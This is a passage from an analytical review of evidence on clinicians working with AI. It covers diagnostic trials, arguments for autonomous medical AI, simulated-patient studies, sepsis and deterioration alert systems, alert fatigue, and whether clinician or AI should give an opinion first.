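Individual trials help to explain the deficit. In the best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

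A second trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, was more encouraging. In it, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. The physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so their review neither improved on the AI's results nor worsened them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so both trials are best treated as historical evidence.

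Clinicians using a newer model still did worse than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the correct kidney diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of written cases with AI suggestions and 37.2% without. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestions, so most of the shortfall must have come from correct suggestions they did not adopt. The 20-point gain may also overstate the AI's benefit, because the comparison group had no reference sources to consult.

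In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians answered requests for specialist advice with help from a language model. Researchers who read the transcripts found that the model had often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the final answer. Physicians who used the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average. If they had adopted everything it suggested and kept their own ideas as well, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

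The physicians and the model therefore each had information that the other missed, so combining their judgments could be more accurate than using either alone. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes an experiment that combined diagnoses from physicians and models. Researchers took more than 2,000 written cases with 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, obtained lists for the same cases from five language models, and merged them by computer. The merged lists were more accurate than those from individual clinicians, single models, or groups of only clinicians or only models. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the result to people and models making different mistakes.

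Each doctor in that experiment gave an independent opinion rather than reviewing an AI's, and a formula combined the opinions, which avoids both automation bias and stubbornness. But *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves that once two partners' errors are too closely correlated, no way of combining their answers can beat the better partner. A clinician who reads the same record as the AI will tend to miss the same things, while one who has examined the patient is more likely to make different mistakes. The proof does not cover discussions in which the partners reach an answer neither had before.

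Practice with these tools might also help. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026), an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model. However, the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

Clinicians and AI seem to work together better on writing than on diagnosis. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, intensive-care physicians edited AI drafts explaining end-of-life care. Health professionals gave 85.4% of the edited versions one of the top scores for medical validity, compared with 64.6% of explanations by physicians alone and 53.3% by AI alone. Editing lets a physician keep the good sentences in a draft and delete the bad ones, which isn't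 possible when choosing between two diagnoses.

### The case for leaving the clinician out

Emanuel and his co-authors use this evidence to attack the assumption that review makes AI safer. Their argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* has three steps:

1. Language models already rival or outperform physicians at five thinking tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
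2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans working with AI.

They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. Their conclusion is the opposite of the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that patients with the best care will have a doctor aided by AI and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

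The third step makes the argument more than a prediction that AI will improve. Emanuel explained it in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Doctors who correct such a system can also introduce errors, and the more accurate it becomes, the more likely their changes are to be mistakes. By the formula, a doctor who caught half of this AI's errors could override only about one correct output in 2,000 before adding more errors than they removed. In Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, no group's rate of catching errors (d) was more than eight times its rate of overriding correct outputs (f). Even with an AI that is right nine times in ten, doctors would need a ratio of nine to break even.

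The step usually holds, but not always. Doctors who see that a system is nearly always right will probably override it less often, so f should fall as a rises. The danger is that d falls too, until they approve everything and review takes up their time without changing accuracy. For review to keep helping as AI improves, doctors would have to get steadily better at telling its rare errors from its correct outputs. They might manage this if they had information the AI lacked, but probably not if they only reread its summary.

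Emanuel and his co-authors also cite algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026), they report that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest in highly trained experts. This fits the radiologists who kept their wrong answers about knees, but it fits less well with the experiments in which doctors gave up right answers for wrong ones. A hospital could face both problems at once.

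Their comparison with chess is weaker. For some years after computers could beat the best players, a human and a computer together beat a computer alone. By 2017 the human had become a hindrance. But in chess both players can see the whole board, and everyone agrees what counts as winning. In medicine, important facts may be missing from the record, and patients want different things from treatment.

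Emanuel and his co-authors write that humans in the loop "will likely worsen patient care", by which they mean care would be worse than with AI alone. Even if all three steps are right, care from AI reviewed by a clinician could still be much better than what patients get today.

### From written cases to patients

The claim that AI already matches or beats physicians rests mostly on simulations. Medical Economics lists the main evidence. Google's AMIE outscored physicians in 159 simulated consultations. Assessors approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult published cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. In a test of 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as physicians did, at lower cost, but the physicians could not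 consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

In a 2026 study in *Science*, Buckley and his co-workers gave OpenAI's o1 and physicians the same notes on 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Working from vital signs, basic details and a nurse's note, o1 made the right diagnosis in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50–55%, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. With fuller notes, the figures were 82% and 70–79%. The AI's lead was larger when information was scarce, but a doctor at the bedside would then be gathering more of it. o1 had only text, and it relied on a nurse who had already seen the patient and decided what to write down.

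o1's advantage in treatment plans was much greater, at 89% to 34%, but those scores came from written management cases and not from the emergency patients. The study compared o1 with doctors, and did not test what doctors would achieve with o1 to help them. Newer models are probably stronger on cases like these, so the open question is whether such scores carry over to patients.

The other study, in *Nature*, tested MIRA, an AI agent from Dresden that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It can take a history, order tests, read the results, and write prescriptions and admission plans, choosing from more than 85,000 options. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists.

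A second AI played the patient and could reveal only what was in the original record. This made the comparison fair, because everyone had access to the same facts, but it also removed the main reason for talking to a patient, which is to learn what the record leaves out, such as a drug the hospital failed to write down. The specialists also had to work through a chatbot in an unfamiliar system, and they could not see whether a patient looked pale or frightened. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) presents the system as a co-pilot for physicians, a more modest use than its autonomy in the experiment would suggest.

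In a study published in *Nature*, AMIE did as well as or better than 21 primary care physicians at managing 100 simulated patients over several visits. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* lists treatment accuracy and test ordering among the measures. Following a patient over time is closer to ordinary practice than making a single diagnosis, but the patients were actors working from scripts, so the study could not show whether the treatment would have made real patients better or worse.

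A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment, the patient can get and tolerate that treatment, and the treatment works. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care in his reply to Emanuel and his co-authors. He cites the physician Avedis Donabedian's division of quality into structure, process and outcome, under which a correct answer on a written case is at most a good process.

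In a Kenyan programme, better clinical decisions did not clearly lead to better patient outcomes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a language model that checks their notes during a visit (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, Penda and OpenAI found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients were not significantly more likely to feel better. A 2026 trial of the tool also found better diagnoses but no significant fall in treatment failure, according to Hindustan Times.

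The Kenyan result has several possible explanations. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have infections that clear up whatever the diagnosis, and different diagnoses may lead to the same treatment. Some patients cannot afford the better treatment. A small benefit is also hard to detect when few patients do badly. If 5% of treatments fail and the AI prevents one in ten of those failures, researchers would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Kenyan result therefore does not prove that the tool has no benefit for patients, but it does show that researchers need to measure patient outcomes as well as errors.

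The trial compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Clinicians saw every patient, so the trial could not show whether the AI would have done better alone. Evidence on results for patients is also rare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term performance on a task instead.

Emanuel and his co-authors' strongest evidence from real patients is a 2023 trial of insulin dosing. Patients with type 2 diabetes who spoke to a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial had only 32 patients, and the software applied a dosing plan that a clinician had prescribed. The task had a clear target, frequent measurements and small, reversible steps, so the result is good evidence for letting software adjust insulin within set limits but much weaker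 evidence for letting it decide what to do about chest pain.

Studies that use written cases can understate or overstate the value of a clinician's review. They may overstate the AI's accuracy, because the facts have already been gathered and tidied, and they prevent the clinician from finding out anything new. Both make review look less useful than it would be in a clinic. If an AI that scored 98% on written cases were right for only 90% of real patients, the clinician in the earlier example would raise its accuracy instead of lowering it. But trial participants work in quiet rooms and know that researchers are watching, so a tired doctor at the end of a shift may catch far fewer errors.

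Emanuel accepts much of this. He told Southwick that only a few studies had taken place in real clinics, and attributed this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. Topol says in the same article that the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". A trial to settle the question would randomly assign patients to a clinician alone, a clinician reviewing an AI, or an AI alone with a clinician on call for emergencies, and then follow their health. Insulin dosing and similar tasks are the natural place to start because mistakes show up quickly and are reversible.

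### When there is no clinician to do the reviewing

W. Nicholson Price II reaches a similar conclusion. Emanuel and his co-authors ask whether a doctor improves a good AI, whereas Price is concerned with places where a doctor may not be available. As The Regulatory Review summarises his argument, most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, and the shortage is worst in poorly funded settings. A system that is safe only when a skilled clinician checks it is therefore unavailable to the patients who need it most.

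Price therefore wants regulators to test some systems as independent tools, in settings where nobody with much medical training will correct them. Experts would check random samples of the systems' decisions afterwards. As long as clinicians remain in the loop, he thinks hospitals should give them a narrow, clearly defined role and train them for it.

The argument against requiring clinicians to approve every output can succeed even if review always improves accuracy. Suppose a cardiologist spends ten minutes reviewing each of 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is 90% accurate, and so raises the number of correct doses from 900 to 932. The review takes about 167 hours, in which the cardiologist could see more than 300 patients for half an hour each, including some who would otherwise see no cardiologist. Whether the 32 additional correct doses do more good than those visits depends on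 how ill the patients in each group are, but a rule that every output needs approval would require the review either way.

The main risk is that an AI may perform worst in the places that have nobody to check it. Price himself describes software that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of signs of disease. A rural clinic could be the last to discover such a failure. Random checks might reveal it, but someone has to pay for them to be done at that clinic.

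In his article about India, Gupta also warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. The worry is that a stopgap becomes permanent, and that governments stop training doctors for the poor because software is cheaper. Price could answer that these patients already get worse care, and that refusing them a tested system does not get them a doctor. Both points seem right, so it may make sense to approve such systems in places with a real shortage of doctors, while measuring whether patients there can still reach a clinician when they need one.

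### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) in the same month as the *JAMA* essay. It gives physicians five lasting responsibilities: to preserve trust through human connection, exercise clinical judgement, lead changes in medical practice, oversee the responsible use of technology, and prepare future generations of the profession.

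The framework allows more delegation than the slogan "physicians have to be in the loop" suggests. Under it, physicians should help decide which work can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology, and where human oversight is still essential. It explicitly does not aim to preserve every task that physicians perform today. A hospital could follow it and let software renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

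The main disagreement is over judgement. According to the framework, physicians remain responsible for balancing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, similarly questioned, in comments to Axios, whether simply performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for autonomous AI, much of which scores treatment plans by whether they follow guidelines. A plan can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for a patient who would rather risk a hospital stay than give up her mornings to treatment.

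But the framework offers no evidence that physicians make these judgements better than an AI would, or that they correct its errors more often than they wrongly override it. It relies on them to intervene when technology fails an individual patient, and the studies of image reading suggest that clinicians often cannot tell when that has happened. Whyte's example of a patient with chest pain is persuasive partly because such a patient needs an examination, an ECG and perhaps a procedure within minutes, so it is little help in deciding who should adjust a stable patient's insulin.

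The framework is most convincing where the physician adds information to the decision, as the cardiologist did by phoning the woman with heart failure. A cardiologist who sees the same body weights as the software and approves or rejects the dose on instinct has to beat the ratio of a to 1 − a, and is less likely to do so as the software improves.

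## Acting on AI trend analyses and alerts

In most trials of AI advice, doctors judge one case at a time and accept or reject one output. On a hospital ward, software that monitors for deterioration continually recalculates a risk score for every patient, most of whom are stable. Nobody could review every score, so the software alerts staff only when one passes a set level. Whether the patient benefits then depends on how a clinician responds.

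### How monitoring differs from a single recommendation

An alert only prompts a clinician to investigate, unlike a recommendation to double a diuretic, which proposes a treatment. A high deterioration score may reflect an infection, internal bleeding, a clot in the lung or a loose sensor, and each needs a different response. A clinician who treats based on the alert alone is guessing which of these is the cause.

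The absence of alerts also influences clinicians. A nurse with eight patients and no alerts may postpone her round to help with a new admission. If one of the eight is getting worse and she doesn't notice, she has made an omission error. Requiring clinicians to approve every AI output would not protect this patient, because there is no output to approve.

Continuous scoring gives the software many more chances to be wrong. A model that updates every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. Suppose each score has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alert, and the errors are unrelated. A stable patient then has about a 91% chance (0.999^96) of getting through the day without a false alert. Over five days, 38% of stable patients would have at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true figure would be lower, but even a 0.1% error rate per score can lead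 to nurses being called to many patients who are well.

The measured accuracy of such a model also depends on whether researchers count patients or scores. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The software, made by Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients later met the criteria for sepsis, but only 3% to 5% of the individual scores above that level came within the 12 hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the same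 software, with 14.5% of alerts correct when counted per patient and 4% when counted per score. The per-patient figure is useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list, while the per-score figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives every high score.

### From a reading to a treatment

Monitoring a patient with AI involves several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose a man is on a ward two days after bowel surgery. A sensor and the nurses record his pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature, and the laboratory adds blood results. The software combines these into a score and alerts his nurse if the score is above a set level. The nurse examines him and calls a doctor if she is worried, and the doctor decides on treatment.

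The readings may be missing or wrong. Epic's model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases in the four health systems arose in that gap. A new device can create a false trend, just as the bedroom carpet did for the woman with heart failure. Missing readings can also be a warning, because a patient may feel too ill to take them. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that summarises home readings for physicians and marks a case urgent if a patient with high blood pressure misses the daily check, whatever the other readings show.

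The score can mislead even when every reading is correct, because treatment changes the trend. Extra oxygen may keep the man's blood oxygen steady while his lungs get worse, and a beta blocker may stop his pulse from rising. Treatment can also make a correct alert look false. If the nurse responds to the alert and the doctor treats an early infection, the man may recover without ever meeting the criteria for deterioration.

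An alert level that works in one hospital may not work in another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed to alert at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's level, it would have missed many more patients.

The alert may also reach the nurse too late. At Emory, half of the correct alerts came less than two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and a quarter came no more than 42 minutes before. That leaves little time to act if the nurse is handing over to the next shift.

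At the bedside, a nurse can ask a patient about pain, feel whether his abdomen is rigid, repeat a doubtful reading and notice that he is more confused than yesterday. If she only rereads the numbers on the screen, she repeats analysis the software has already done.

The treatment itself can do harm. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute over giving patients in septic shock a fixed 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. This man would receive 2.1 litres. If he also had heart failure, fluid could build up in his lungs, so even a correct sepsis alert does not determine how much he should be given.

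### What 1,000 patients would look like

False alerts outnumber true ones even when a model is fairly accurate, because few patients deteriorate. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. The model has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of those who will deteriorate, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who won't. A nurse then examines everyone the model flags. Her bedside check has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On average, the results are:

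| Group | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Share who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Patients with an alert | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Alert and a worrying bedside check | 14.4 | 19.6 | 42% |
| Patients without an alert | 4 | 882 | 0.5% |

The bedside check triples the share of alarms that are true and avoids calls to the doctor about 78 stable patients. It also misses 1.6 patients who are getting worse, so the nurse should recheck later those who seem well.

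These results depend on how common deterioration is. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate. At a rate of 5%, 30% of the same model's alerts would be correct.

Before any alert, the odds that a patient will deteriorate are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alert is eight times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate as for one who won't (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 8 to 49. A worrying bedside check is 4.5 times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate (90% against 20%), so it raises the odds further to 36 to 49, a probability of 42%.

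This multiplication is valid only if the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose pain gives some patients a fast pulse, which triggers half of the 98 false alerts and also worries the nurse. She passes on all 49 of these, plus 20% of the other 49, which makes about 59 false alarms. Only 20% of the alarms that reach the doctor are true, although the nurse's specificity across the whole hospital could still be 80%. Knowing about the alert could have the same effect by making her expect to find something wrong.

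The four missed patients have no alert to prompt a check. Giving all 886 patients without an alert the full bedside check would find 3.6 of the four but produce about 176 false alarms. These patients depend on routine contact, such as a nurse who brings the tablets and notices that someone has stopped eating. *Nurses as guardians of time* makes a similar case for older patients, in whom subtle changes can come hours or days before obvious deterioration. Without an alert, a patient's estimated risk does fall from 2% to 0.5%. But if nurses respond by visiting these patients less often, the hospital may miss more of the four even as it finds more of the 16.

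### Whether the software knows before the staff do

A sepsis alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had this weakness because its inputs included antibiotic orders, so to some extent it was detecting that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

The standard measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the software. At the alert level they studied, it flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic,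 the software's developer, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise. Later studies found similarly poor results, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65.

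Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) showed that the first version's AUC depended heavily on when the scores were taken. It was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 with only those from before clinicians had begun to act.

The second version does much better on this test. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues assumed that clinicians recognised sepsis when they first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Using only scores from before that order, they found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, and correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before it. This is good evidence that the software can flag sepsis before clinicians order tests or treatment, but not necessarily before staff suspect it, because a nurse may worry for hours before anyone orders a test. The definition of sepsis also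 required cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated could not count as cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Other developers deliberately set out to detect clinicians' suspicion. CONCERN, an early warning system from Columbia University and its partners, looks for signs of worry in nurses' notes, such as extra comments and more frequent measurements. Nurses can see that a patient has turned pale or is slightly confused before the vital signs change, but doctors rarely read those notes. The software combines the signs into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole team can see. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues tried the same idea with the pager messages clinicians send each other in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026).

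Such a model does not replace contact with the patient, because its data come from that contact. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, CONCERN's lead researcher, says it would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital cut nursing time because the icon seemed reliable, nurses would write fewer notes, which would make the icon less reliable.

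### Whether alerts save lives

Early trials suggested that accurate predictions alone do not help patients. *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration in patients* covered eight wards between 2007 and 2011. Patients who triggered an alert were several times as likely to die as those who didn't, so the algorithm was identifying patients at high risk, but sending the alerts to ward nurses reduced neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), alerts for 571 patients either went to a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, or stayed hidden. Deaths and transfers were again similar in both groups, although patients whose alerts reached the team went home about a day sooner.

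The best-known evidence for responding promptly comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment for how ill the patients were. However, doctors may respond faster when sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, and the researchers could adjust only for what was in the record, not for what doctors saw at the bedside. In May 2026, HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* announced that the FDA had cleared TREWS. The 2022 study could not show that the system itself reduces mortality, because every patient had an alert and the study compared only quick and slow responses.

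Randomised trials are less prone to this problem, and the recent ones are more encouraging. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on a sepsis alert in random order. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to acknowledge and document it. Patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

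The Saudi alert used no machine learning. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Somebody had to look at the patient to record their mental state. A simple rule with a required response saved lives, but the comparison wards had no electronic screening, so the trial cannot show whether a more sophisticated score would have done better.

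An AI warning has also reduced deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software warned physicians when a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group and 4.3% of the others had died. The difference barely reached statistical significance.

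*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest benefit. The trial randomly assigned 37 of 74 hospital units to see the coloured icon and followed 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower in the units with the icon. Hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help, so the icon apparently worked by making staff aware of each other's concern. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, possibly because staff moved patients earlier.

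That rise also complicates the result. The researchers followed each patient only to the first serious event, so a death counted only if it came before any sepsis, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer. The main comparison would not include the death of a patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later. More transfers could therefore lower the death count without preventing any deaths. The raw death rates quoted by NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% against 0.95%, come from the same count. They are also not adjusted for the number of intensive care units, which was 12 in the comparison group and nine in the icon group, although the 35.6% figure is. The benefit may well be real, but a count of all deaths in hospital would be more convincing.

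Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes 11 New Jersey hospitals that used Epic's deterioration score to alert rapid response teams. Deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for risk and by 18% after it, so about a quarter of the apparent gain came from differences between the patients. Other improvements in care could account for some of the rest. The *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial*, sponsored by the University of Maryland, Baltimore, should give a clearer answer. It has a planned enrolment of 150,000 patients and will test a sepsis score and a deterioration score, separately and together.

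### When the patient is at home

No clinician is nearby when a patient is at home, so a response to an alert has to start with a call or a visit. Three large heart failure trials tested monitoring with different kinds of response. The trials predate today's AI, but the problem of who answers an alert has not changed.

Sarwat Chaudhry and colleagues (2010) asked patients to report their symptoms and weight to an automated telephone line every day, and clinicians reviewed the answers. Among 1,653 patients, 52.3% of those with monitoring died or returned to hospital within six months, compared with 51.5% of those without it. One in seven patients assigned to the line never used it. Michael Ong and colleagues (2016) combined monitoring with regular coaching calls from nurses, who passed on concerns to the patients' own doctors. The combination made no significant difference to readmissions among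 1,437 patients.

In Germany, Friedrich Koehler and colleagues (2018) got a better result in a study of 1,571 patients. Physicians and specialist nurses staffed a monitoring centre around the clock and could arrange a change of medicine or a hospital admission. About 8 in every 100 monitored patients died each year, compared with about 11 in every 100 patients who were not monitored.

These results suggest that a human response is necessary but not sufficient, and that it helps most when the person who responds can change the treatment quickly. But the German trial also differed in its patients, equipment and health system. To isolate the effect of follow-up, researchers would need to give every patient the same sensors and randomly vary who responds and how fast.

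Follow-up takes time that clinics may not have. If a programme monitors 500 patients and each stable patient has a 5% chance of a false alert on any day, staff will have about 25 false alerts a day. At ten minutes a call, that is more than four hours of work. Software that summarises the readings might free some of this time, but three physicians who reviewed 24 AI-written reports in a pilot by Zhang and colleagues saved no time. They changed only about 8% of the text, but still felt obliged to check all of it. Medicare already makes live communication with the patient a condition of payment for some remote monitoring.

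### Alert fatigue and the freedom to disregard an alert

Clinicians who receive many false alerts begin to ignore them, which researchers call alert fatigue. In the example of 1,000 patients, nurses answer 114 alerts to find 16 patients. At ten minutes each, they spend 71 minutes at the bedside for every true alert. The burden can be heavier in practice, as in the four US health systems, where staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

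Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in primary care, where software reminds doctors about tests and treatments. Doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. It is sensible to pay less attention to a warning that is nearly always false, but harmful to stop looking before knowing which alerts are false. If nurses skipped half of the 114 alerts at random, they would reach eight of the 16 patients on average.

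Hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing repeats. In the US study, an eight-hour silence after each alert would have cut the total substantially, but it would not have made the remaining alerts more accurate. A patient who had a false alert at nine in the morning and started to deteriorate at noon would also get no new alert until five. Nguyen and colleagues suggest other methods, such as less intrusive notices for moderate scores and no alerts while staff are already treating the patient. They also describe Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the score and decides whether to involve the ward. Patients received antibiotics sooner with this system, but this does not show that fewer died.

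Such a filter works only if the nurse is allowed to conclude that the alert is wrong. Lisa Bannon's Wall Street Journal article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) describes a cancer nurse in California whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. The nurse thought the cause was his leukaemia, which can produce a similar blood pattern. Hospital rules required a blood test unless a doctor agreed to override the alert, and she could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the blood, and the alert turned out to be false. In a union survey that Bannon cites, 24% of 1,042 nurses said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of these, only 17% could override it on their own authority. Nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

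Clinicians who are free to dismiss alerts do so often. In an early study of TREWS, they evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed only 38% of those. Most of the dismissals were probably right, because many sepsis alerts are false, but some would have been wrong. A sensible rule would require someone to see the patient within a set time and let that person decide whether the alert matters. The nurse in California had already assessed the patient, which the software could not do, and a blood test added a small risk for a patient with weak immunity.

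Nurses also need to be free to call for help when the score is low. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before vital signs change. If a doctor refuses to come because the score is low, the hospital loses its best chance of finding the four patients in 1,000 whom the model misses.

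## Ways to keep clinical judgement independent and practised

A doctor who refuses to see a patient because the AI's score is low has let the score replace his own judgement. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first, warning clinicians about doubtful outputs, hiding those outputs, and having the AI explain its reasoning. These remedies protect the clinician's judgement within a single decision. Clinicians also need practice, because they cannot judge independently if they can no longer read a scan or set a dose unaided.

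### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer should keep clinicians from anchoring on it. However, this form of cognitive forcing did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared consulting AI before and after giving one's own answers. The researchers gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a collaborator. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. The system compared the physician's and AI's opinions in a table and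 commented on each diagnosis.

Physicians averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The three-point gap between consulting it second and seeing it first could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers most likely to affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

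The result gives little support to the idea that clinicians should always assess a case before seeing the AI's answer. However, Everett and colleagues deliberately introduced no errors, and GPT-4 scored at least as high on these cases as either group of physicians, so those who relied on it usually did better. The trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

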